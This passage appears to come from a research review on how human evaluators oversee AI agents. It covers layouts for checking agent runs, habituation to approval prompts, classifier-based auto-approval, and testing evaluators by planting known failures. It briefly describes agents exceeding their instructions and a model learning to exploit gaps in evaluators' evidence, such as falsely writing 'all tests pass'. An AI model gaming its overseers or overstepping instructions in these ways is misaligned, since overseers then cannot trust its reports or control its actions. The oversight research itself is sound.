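Hiding the agent's process can also make evaluation harder. One participant found an error by noticing that the agent had skipped a required check of whether a reviewer had children. Several participants felt lost when the specification separated the facts from the steps that had produced them.

### Finding errors faster without finding more

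For the third study, the researchers added requirements and assumptions to Magentic-UI's normal layout and linked each one to highlighted passages in the text and screenshots. A green check mark meant the agent had met a requirement, a yellow question mark meant this was unknown, and a red cross meant the evidence contradicted it. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the normal layout and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong, and the researchers balanced the tasks between the layouts.

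| Measure | Normal layout | New layout | Hedges' *g* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% | 0.18 |
| Time taken when participants caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 |
| Confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 |
| Confidence when they accepted a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 | −0.23 |

Hedges' *g* is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the results, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. These estimates are all uncertain because there were so few participants. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.52 to 0.94 for accuracy and from 0.01 to 1.88 for confidence in wrong answers, and the interval for time includes zero.

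The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each layout. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from right answers, two of which participants had rejected with the normal layout.

The change in confidence is more worrying. With the normal layout, participants were noticeably less sure when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one, so a team could have sent low-confidence approvals for a second review. With the new layout, participants could be confident and wrong, like the developers who missed silent defects in code. Participants were about equally sure whether the answer they accepted was right or wrong, so low confidence no longer signalled a likely mistake.

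The researchers suggest that the check marks may have raised participants' confidence, but they did not test the layout without the marks. They based the marks on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met got a green check mark. Participants could use the web freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference in accuracy between the layouts.

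### When the display leaves out a page

HANSEL goes further than highlighting and hides most of the run. It divides the log into steps and groups consecutive steps at the same web address into a page. A language model then selects the pages that matter, and the software rebuilds each one by repeating the agent's searches, clicks and filters on the live website. Evaluators can correct a wrong search directly on the page, although a price there may have changed since the run.

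In the 96 runs, the human annotators marked 211 pages as evidence, and HANSEL missed about 29 of them, or 14%. If HANSEL is equally likely to miss each page, independently of the others, it has a 26% chance of missing at least one in a run with two evidence pages and a 52% chance in a run with five.

Unlike the log, HANSEL's screen gives evaluators no way to tell a missed page from one that didn't matter, because neither appears.

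Perfect recall would not fully solve this, because recall measures only how well HANSEL finds the pages that annotators counted as evidence. The annotators did not count failed attempts or blocked pages, and HANSEL's instructions to the model also exclude blocked pages and abandoned plans. Suppose an agent tries to open a museum's official price list, fails a CAPTCHA, and takes the price from an old blog. HANSEL would show the blog but not the failed attempt to reach a better source.

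In the 14-person study, HANSEL made participants faster and more confident, but not clearly more accurate. Screen recordings suggest that they saved time by doing less browsing of their own. In about a quarter of the successful checks with the ordinary interface, participants began by doing the task themselves in a browser. Nobody did this with HANSEL, and in half of the successful checks with it, participants never left the tool. Repeating the task is slow, but it can lead an evaluator to pages that the agent never visited.

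A display can keep most of the time saved by selecting pages and still show which pages it leaves out. Beside the selected pages, it could include the note "2 of 5 visited pages shown" and list the other three by name, each with a reason such as "blocked" or "not used". Software can produce the count and the list from the log. Zhang and colleagues did not test this kind of display.

### Approving one action at a time

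An approval prompt has the narrowest layout, showing a single action for the evaluator to approve or reject. Whether the action is safe often depends on something outside the prompt. For example, deleting an old folder is reasonable if its contents have been copied, but the prompt may not show that the copy failed three steps earlier.

Many approval prompts also show a command without its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 31 of these, the prompt was uninformative. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains. In 80 of the 105, the user had approved all actions in advance, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session.

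Those who still see the prompts approve nearly all of them. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approved 93% of prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and 97% according to the later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These rates alone don't show carelessness, since a careful user would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% of the commands were safe.

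The later post describes a controlled experiment that provides better evidence. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks, and one prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which suggests that testers paid less attention as the prompts kept recurring, an effect called habituation.

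But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been less careful from the start. The testers were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic was arguing for an automated replacement. Still, software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also described clicking through familiar prompts and becoming less careful over time.

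Clearer wording may help, but it isn't enough. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of these, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond the assigned tasks. The prompts described each action in plain language, including any recipient or amount. Participants who had to approve or reject every action still allowed 40% of the unrequested ones. Some of these approvals may have been deliberate, since 30 of 34 people allowed a harmless call to confirm a flight.

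Another group in Yan's study set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules. The average number of prompts fell from 18 to 10.9, but this group blocked 20 percentage points fewer of the unrequested actions than the group that was asked about each action. When a prompt for an unrequested action appeared, they approved it 67% of the time. Fewer prompts therefore did not make people more selective, at least over one short session. Participants in both groups felt equally in control.

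### What developers changed

Anthropic responded by taking most of these decisions away from users. In auto mode, Claude Code can read files and edit those inside the project without asking. An AI classifier checks riskier actions and blocks those it labels dangerous. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic made this the default for individual and team subscribers in August 2026, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar mode called Auto-review.

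The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the paid testers saw. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

Researchers have proposed several improvements to the prompts that remain. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests showing whether the user could undo the action. Yan suggests that reversible actions go ahead after a short countdown unless the user cancels. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue for adding friction at important moments to make evaluators stop and think. None of the three papers tests its suggestion.

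Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see, compared with 3% of individual prompts. That doesn't necessarily make it better to ask for approval of a whole plan. Users may reject a plan simply because they want a different design, so the rejection rate doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous step. The agent may also depart from the plan after they approve it.

### Choosing a layout

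The studies support some layout choices better than others. The examples here come from the aquarium task.

| Choice | Example | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Put requirements and assumptions first | Requirement: the price of a youth ticket. Assumption: the family does not live in Washington State | Tested. The specification did best of three layouts, but on different tasks. The later combined layout caught no more errors |
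| Show missing evidence as missing | "Youth price not found. The agent used an estimate" | Part of the combined layout, but not tested separately |
| Link each item to the raw record | A link from the adult price to the page where the agent read it | Tested together with other features. It seems to save time, with no clear gain in accuracy |
| Let the agent set no check marks | An empty box beside each requirement, for the evaluator to tick | Proposed only |

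Requirements give evaluators something to check besides whether the steps seem sensible. The user or operator should settle the requirements before the run, as with the scope of a review. But most assumptions emerge only during the run. In the Microsoft studies, people identified assumptions by hand, and an automated system would probably miss some. Two participants in the third study suspected that the overview was incomplete when it listed few or no assumptions.

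A yellow question mark for "unknown" is easy to skim past, so the screen should show missing items in words, above the items the agent found. It should also distinguish missing evidence from contradictory evidence, because the evaluator needs to look for the price if the screen shows "youth price not found" but reject the answer if it shows "the website lists a different price."

Some of the evidence against letting the agent set check marks comes from tests with an AI reviewer, and people may respond differently. Anthropic gives its classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, because these could persuade it to allow something dangerous. The classifier did worse at catching actions that exceeded the user's instructions when it also received the agent's messages and the tool results. Software can still mark facts that it checks itself, such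 as whether the search filter was set to Detroit, as long as the screen shows who or what set each mark.

Flowcharts did badly in the second Microsoft study, but they can help with a different task, answering specific questions about an agent's run. In *From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026), 20 people answered questions about coding agents' runs, such as where an error had occurred. They answered 95% correctly in an average of 44 seconds with a flowchart that showed failed actions in red, compared with 76% in 100 seconds with an ordinary text log. *AgentGUI* (2026) reports a similar gain in accuracy, from 80% to 93%, in a study of eight people who looked up information in agents' runs.

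Neither study had participants decide whether to accept an agent's answer. Software can colour a failed command red, but it leaves a search in the wrong city unmarked because that search runs without an error. A flowchart therefore probably suits an investigator who already knows that something went wrong, while an evaluator deciding whether to approve the work needs to see the requirements first.

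Designers should not choose a layout just because people like it. *XAGEN* (Wang, Koh and colleagues, 2025) found that eight users preferred a flowchart with AI-written assessments to ordinary logs, but it measured only their opinions, not how many errors they found. Opinions of the same layout can also conflict. In the second Microsoft study, Magentic-UI's normal layout had the worst average ranking for overall preference but the best for helping people check an answer.

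## Testing the evidence with planted failures

Opinions of a layout can mislead, so a team should measure how often evaluators catch failures before it relies on a design. It can do this by planting known failures and checking whether evaluators notice them.

Suppose a company's human evaluators review a coding agent's bug fixes by reading the diff and the agent's summary. The company wants to know whether they would catch more failures if they saw the tool log instead of the summary.

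### Running the test

1. Choose failures from the table of blind spots, such as a skipped test run or a deleted test. Include a few that neither the summary nor the log should reveal.
2. Plant each failure in a realistic run.
3. Add clean runs of the same tasks, prepared in the same way.
4. Assign evaluators at random to the summary or the log. Show every run to both groups, but never show the same run to one person twice.
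5. Record each verdict, the reason for it, the time it took and the evaluator's confidence.
6. Afterwards, go through the missed failures with the evaluators to learn whether the evidence lacked them or people overlooked or misread them.

Evaluators should flag planted failures that neither channel reveals about as often as they flag clean runs. If they flag these failures more often, something about the runs is showing that they were planted.

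Making a failure happen is better than editing the record of a successful run. If someone deletes the test call from a finished log, the agent may still refer to the test results later, and evaluators may notice the contradiction instead of the missing call. The company could instead give a copy of the agent an instruction to skip the tests, and omit that instruction from the evidence. The diff, the log and the summary would then all come from the same run. These runs should happen in an isolated copy of the project, and nobody should use them to train a model. Evaluators should know that the company plants failures, but not where.

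A rejection should count as a detection only if the evaluator names the failure. An evaluator might reject a run because of its variable names without noticing that the tests never ran. The company should also record what evaluators do next, because noticing a problem may not change their decision. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts rated teaching videos and then checked an AI system's ratings, some of which contained planted errors. They objected to 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. But they revised their own ratings in 21% of the cases with a planted error, hardly more than the 17% of cases they revised when the AI was right.

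### How many failures to plant

If evaluators with the tool log catch 14 of 20 planted failures, their observed detection rate *p* is 70%. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the true rate:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *n* is the number of planted failures, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If evaluators catch 14 of 20 planted failures, the interval runs from about 48% to 85%, so the company learns little more than that they catch roughly half of such failures or more. If they catch 70 of 100, the interval runs from 60% to 78%.

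Comparing two channels takes more data. If the true detection rates are 70% and 85%, the company needs about 120 judgments of planted failures per channel for an 80% chance of a statistically significant difference. If the rates are 70% and 90%, it needs about 60 per channel.

These figures assume that every judgment is independent, but some evaluators are more careful than others, so judgments by the same person tend to be correlated. If 20 people judge five failures each, and two judgments by the same person have a correlation of 0.2, the 100 judgments give about as much information as 100/(1 + 4 × 0.2) ≈ 56 independent ones. Some failures are also much harder to notice than others, as the silent-defect study showed, so 20 different failures are much more informative than 20 copies of one.

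Teams need many clean runs to measure false alarms, even though using few would save time. For example, two false alarms in 20 clean runs is a rate of 10%, with an interval from 3% to 30%.

### What an alarm is worth

A test usually contains far more failures than ordinary work does. Suppose 1% of real runs fail, and evaluators catch 70% of failures and wrongly flag 10% of good runs. In 10,000 runs, they will catch 70 of the 100 failures and wrongly flag 990 good runs, so only 70 of the 1,060 flagged runs, or about 7%, are failures.

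The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on the false alarm rate. At a rate of 3%, about 19% of alarms would be real, and at 30%, only about 2%. With only 20 clean runs in the test, the company cannot estimate the rate well enough to know how many people it needs to follow up the alarms. An approval lowers the chance that a run is a failure from 1% to about 0.3%, since 30 of the 8,940 runs that evaluators approve are failures. Whether 30 missed failures are acceptable depends on what the agent can damage.

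### Combining two channels

A second channel may catch failures that the first one misses. If each channel misses 30% of failures and their misses are independent, only 9% of failures (0.3 × 0.3) get past both. If the channels share a blind spot, up to 30% could get past both, and at that limit the second channel would add nothing.

Most pairs fall in between. Suppose that 20% of failures are invisible in both channels, and that each channel's evaluators independently miss an eighth of the rest. Each channel misses 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 30%, as before, but both miss 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125² ≈ 21%. The separate detection rates don't show how often both channels miss the same failure. To estimate that joint rate, the company has to show the same failures to different people through each channel, calculate both miss rates for each failure, multiply them, and average the products over all the failures.

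Two people looking at the same evidence may miss different things. According to *Errors in visual search*, people miss clearly visible targets almost at random, so a second look has a good chance of finding them. When targets are hard to see, people more often miss the same ones again, so a different channel or a display that draws attention to the target would help more than another reader.

Adding a channel also adds false alarms. If two channels each wrongly flag 10% of good runs, independently of each other, and the company investigates every run that either one flags, it will investigate 19% of its good runs.

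### When failures are rare

Evaluators may also behave differently in a test because they see so many failures. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search pictures somewhat like airport baggage scans. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists later studies that found the same pattern with letters, driving hazards and medical images.

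Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, repeated the experiment with 20 people who looked for tools among other objects. Half of the participants could press a key to correct their previous answer. Another study, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, used data from a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items, some of which almost never appeared.

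| Search | Common targets missed | Rare targets missed |
|---|---|---|
| Wolfe and colleagues, 2005 | 7% (in half of pictures) | 30% (in 1%) |
| Fleck and Mitroff, no corrections | 10% (in half) | 31% (in 2%) |
| Fleck and Mitroff, corrections allowed | 4% (in half) | 10% (in 2%) |
| Game players | 8% (items that appeared more than 1% of the time) | 73% (items under 0.15%) |

The game's common and rare targets were different items, so the rarest may also have been harder to recognize. Still, the results suggest that how often each kind of target appears matters, as well as how often targets appear overall. An evaluator who often sees skipped tests may still be unprepared for an agent that emails a customer list to a stranger.

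*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People were much less willing to report a target when targets were rare (Hedges' *g* = −1.80), but rarity had no clear effect on how well they could tell targets from other items (*g* = 0.13, interval −0.11 to 0.37). Smaller studies found larger shifts, so the average may overstate the effect.

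Signal detection theory, which Caruso and colleagues use, separates these two effects. Sensitivity is

*d′* = Φ⁻¹(*H*) − Φ⁻¹(*F*),

where *H* is the detection rate, *F* is the false alarm rate, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on a bell curve. An evaluator with *H* = 70% and *F* = 10% has *d′* ≈ 1.81. Suppose that real failures are so rare that this evaluator becomes more reluctant to raise an alarm, and *F* falls to 2%. With the same *d′*, the detection rate drops to about 40%. A larger share of alarms would then be real (17%, when 1% of runs fail), but the evaluator would miss twice as many failures as the test predicted.

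### How far this applies to transcripts

None of these experiments used AI transcripts. The effect extends beyond pictures, since people who sort emails also miss more cyberattacks when attacks are rare. But the effect may depend heavily on speed. In Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, people took less than three seconds per picture on average, and many of their misses were hasty key presses that they corrected when given the chance. An evaluator who reads a transcript for ten minutes is unlikely to approve it by reflex. A coding agent's approval prompts are much closer to the laboratory task, because they are frequent, quick to answer and nearly always harmless.

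Slow readers can still lose concentration, though. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, studied 60 people and attributed most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. A long transcript would do little to prevent that. Experience may not prevent misses either, since Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professionals such as radiologists.

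The shift was larger in studies where people learned after every trial whether they had been right, probably because they kept hearing that there was nothing to find. Evaluators of AI work seldom get such feedback, so the effect on them may be smaller or could even reverse. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people who saw fewer examples of a category began to include borderline cases that they had previously left out. An evaluator who rarely sees an agent break a rule might similarly start flagging trivial departures from it.

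A team can find out which way its own evaluators' judgments shift by running the test at two failure rates. But at a rate of 1%, evaluators have to review 2,000 runs to see 20 planted failures. Mixing planted failures into ordinary work over several months requires less extra reviewing.

### Planting failures in daily work

Airports already test screeners with planted threats. Threat image projection inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the scan of a passenger's belongings, and the screener then learns that it was a test. Many countries require it, according to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports must retrain and pass a test before they return to work if their detection rate falls below a minimum.

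At one European airport, screeners caught 88% of the fake threats projected into their X-ray images. That figure may overstate how well they find real weapons, because a screener can also score well by learning to spot projected images that look wrong. When 51 screeners rated 600 of the images, they found that 34% looked wrong in some way. Some threats seemed to pass through another object, and others lay where no terrorist would hide them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. These problems affected only 8% of the threats projected into bags and were much more common among loose items in trays.

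Planted failures can also help evaluators detect real failures, but only similar ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to find rare letters and added extra trials with a known target. In one experiment, people looked for both T and O. When every extra trial contained a T, they found more of the real Ts but no more of the real Os. Eye tracking in another experiment showed that people looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen most often in the extra trials.

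If the company plants only skipped tests, its evaluators will therefore probably get better at noticing those, and its measured detection rate will rise even though they miss other failures as often as before. The company should vary the kinds of failure it plants and use some kinds only occasionally. Feedback helped people find the less frequent target too, so the company should promptly tell evaluators which planted failures they missed.

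A team could instead use the extra effort to have two people review each item. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cancer cases did no better than having two people read each scan. However, double reading does not measure how much a team misses.

### Reviewers with and without AI critiques

The best-known use of planted failures in AI oversight is an OpenAI experiment reported in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024). OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug as if they had found it in a review. It also asked them to check that an AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs noticeably subtler.

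Other contractors then reviewed the code. They came from the pool that supplied ratings for ChatGPT's training and had a median of five years' experience with Python. They could run the code, and typically spent about 50 minutes on each example. Both ChatGPT and CriticGPT, a model trained to write critiques, still caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. The researchers thought this was mainly because people made fewer comments, and secondarily because they lacked some relevant knowledge, such as familiarity with particular Python libraries.

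In another condition, reviewers started from CriticGPT's critique and could edit it. Their reviews were more complete than those of people working alone, and had fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's own. But they were no more complete than CriticGPT's, so people contributed mainly by deleting bad comments.

The researchers also ran CriticGPT on answers that a first rater had called "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem and a person checked it, the problem substantially lowered the rating 24% of the time. A second rater working without critiques lowered the rating that much for only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison favours CriticGPT because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged, but the results do show that raters had approved faulty work.

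The experiment used short pieces of code and models from the GPT-4 family, so its results provide little evidence of how today's systems compare with people. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a later controlled study with less encouraging results. AI-written reviews led expert developers to find more minor issues, but didn't increase the number of serious issues they found, save them time or make them more confident. A team that tests AI critiques should therefore report detection of serious failures separately, since an increase in the total may come entirely from minor ones.

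AI reviewers also have blind spots. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Claude caught all five textbook bugs, such as a mistake in the leap-year rule, on every attempt. Its detection rate ranged from 0% to 100% for bugs that only someone who knew the program's purpose would recognize. In all five reviews of one function that used the wrong method to estimate a rate, Claude raised a different concern and declared the code correct. Detection rates varied just as widely in a test of four models from three developers. These tests covered only a few functions, but agreement among five reviews is weak evidence if they all come from the same model.

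### Can planted failures stand in for real ones?

Planted failures may be easier to find than natural ones, and a team that planted only textbook bugs would conclude that Claude misses nothing. They can also be harder to find. McAleese and colleagues found that people had more trouble spotting inserted bugs than natural bugs from ChatGPT answers, because a rater had already caught all the natural bugs in their collection. Nobody knows how either kind compares with the natural bugs that every rater missed. McAleese and colleagues suggest training models to insert subtle bugs that resemble a model's own mistakes, which might narrow the gap in difficulty between planted and natural bugs.

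Evaluators may also learn what planted failures look like, as airport screeners do. McAleese and colleagues checked for this by training models to tell altered code from unaltered code. Small models did poorly, though larger ones did better. A simpler check is to ask evaluators after the test which runs they think contained a planted failure, and why. If they mention odd timestamps or a change in writing style, the team should replace those runs.

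The hardest problem is that a model trained on evaluators' ratings may find a gap in the evidence that nobody thought to test. Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers cannot list in advance every sequence of actions a flexible agent might take or every way it might fail. A high detection rate therefore applies only to the kinds of failure in the test.

Retesting after each model change helps if the team makes new runs with the new model. Old recordings would give the same result even if the new model had learned to write "all tests pass" every time. The team should also add any new kinds of failure that users or investigators have reported since the last test.

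To find failures that nobody has imagined, the team has to investigate some ordinary runs using every log, the final environment state and as much time as necessary. Suppose that evaluators review 10,000 runs and flag 400, of which 40 are real failures. Investigators then examine a random 300 of the 9,600 approved runs and find two more failures. At that rate, the approved runs would contain about 64 failures, and the evaluators' detection rate would be 40/(40 + 64) ≈ 38%, far below the 70% in the planted test.

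Two failures are too few to show whether the planted failures were too easy, because the 95% interval for the detection rate runs from about 15% to 70%. If investigators examined 1,500 approved runs and found ten failures, the interval would narrow to between 25% and 53%, which would show that they were. Most teams can't do that many full investigations after every update, but they can examine a larger share of the runs in which the agent could have done serious damage, as long as they weight the runs to correct for the uneven sampling. Even a small sample is useful, because if it turns up an unfamiliar kind of failure, the team can plant that kind in the next test.
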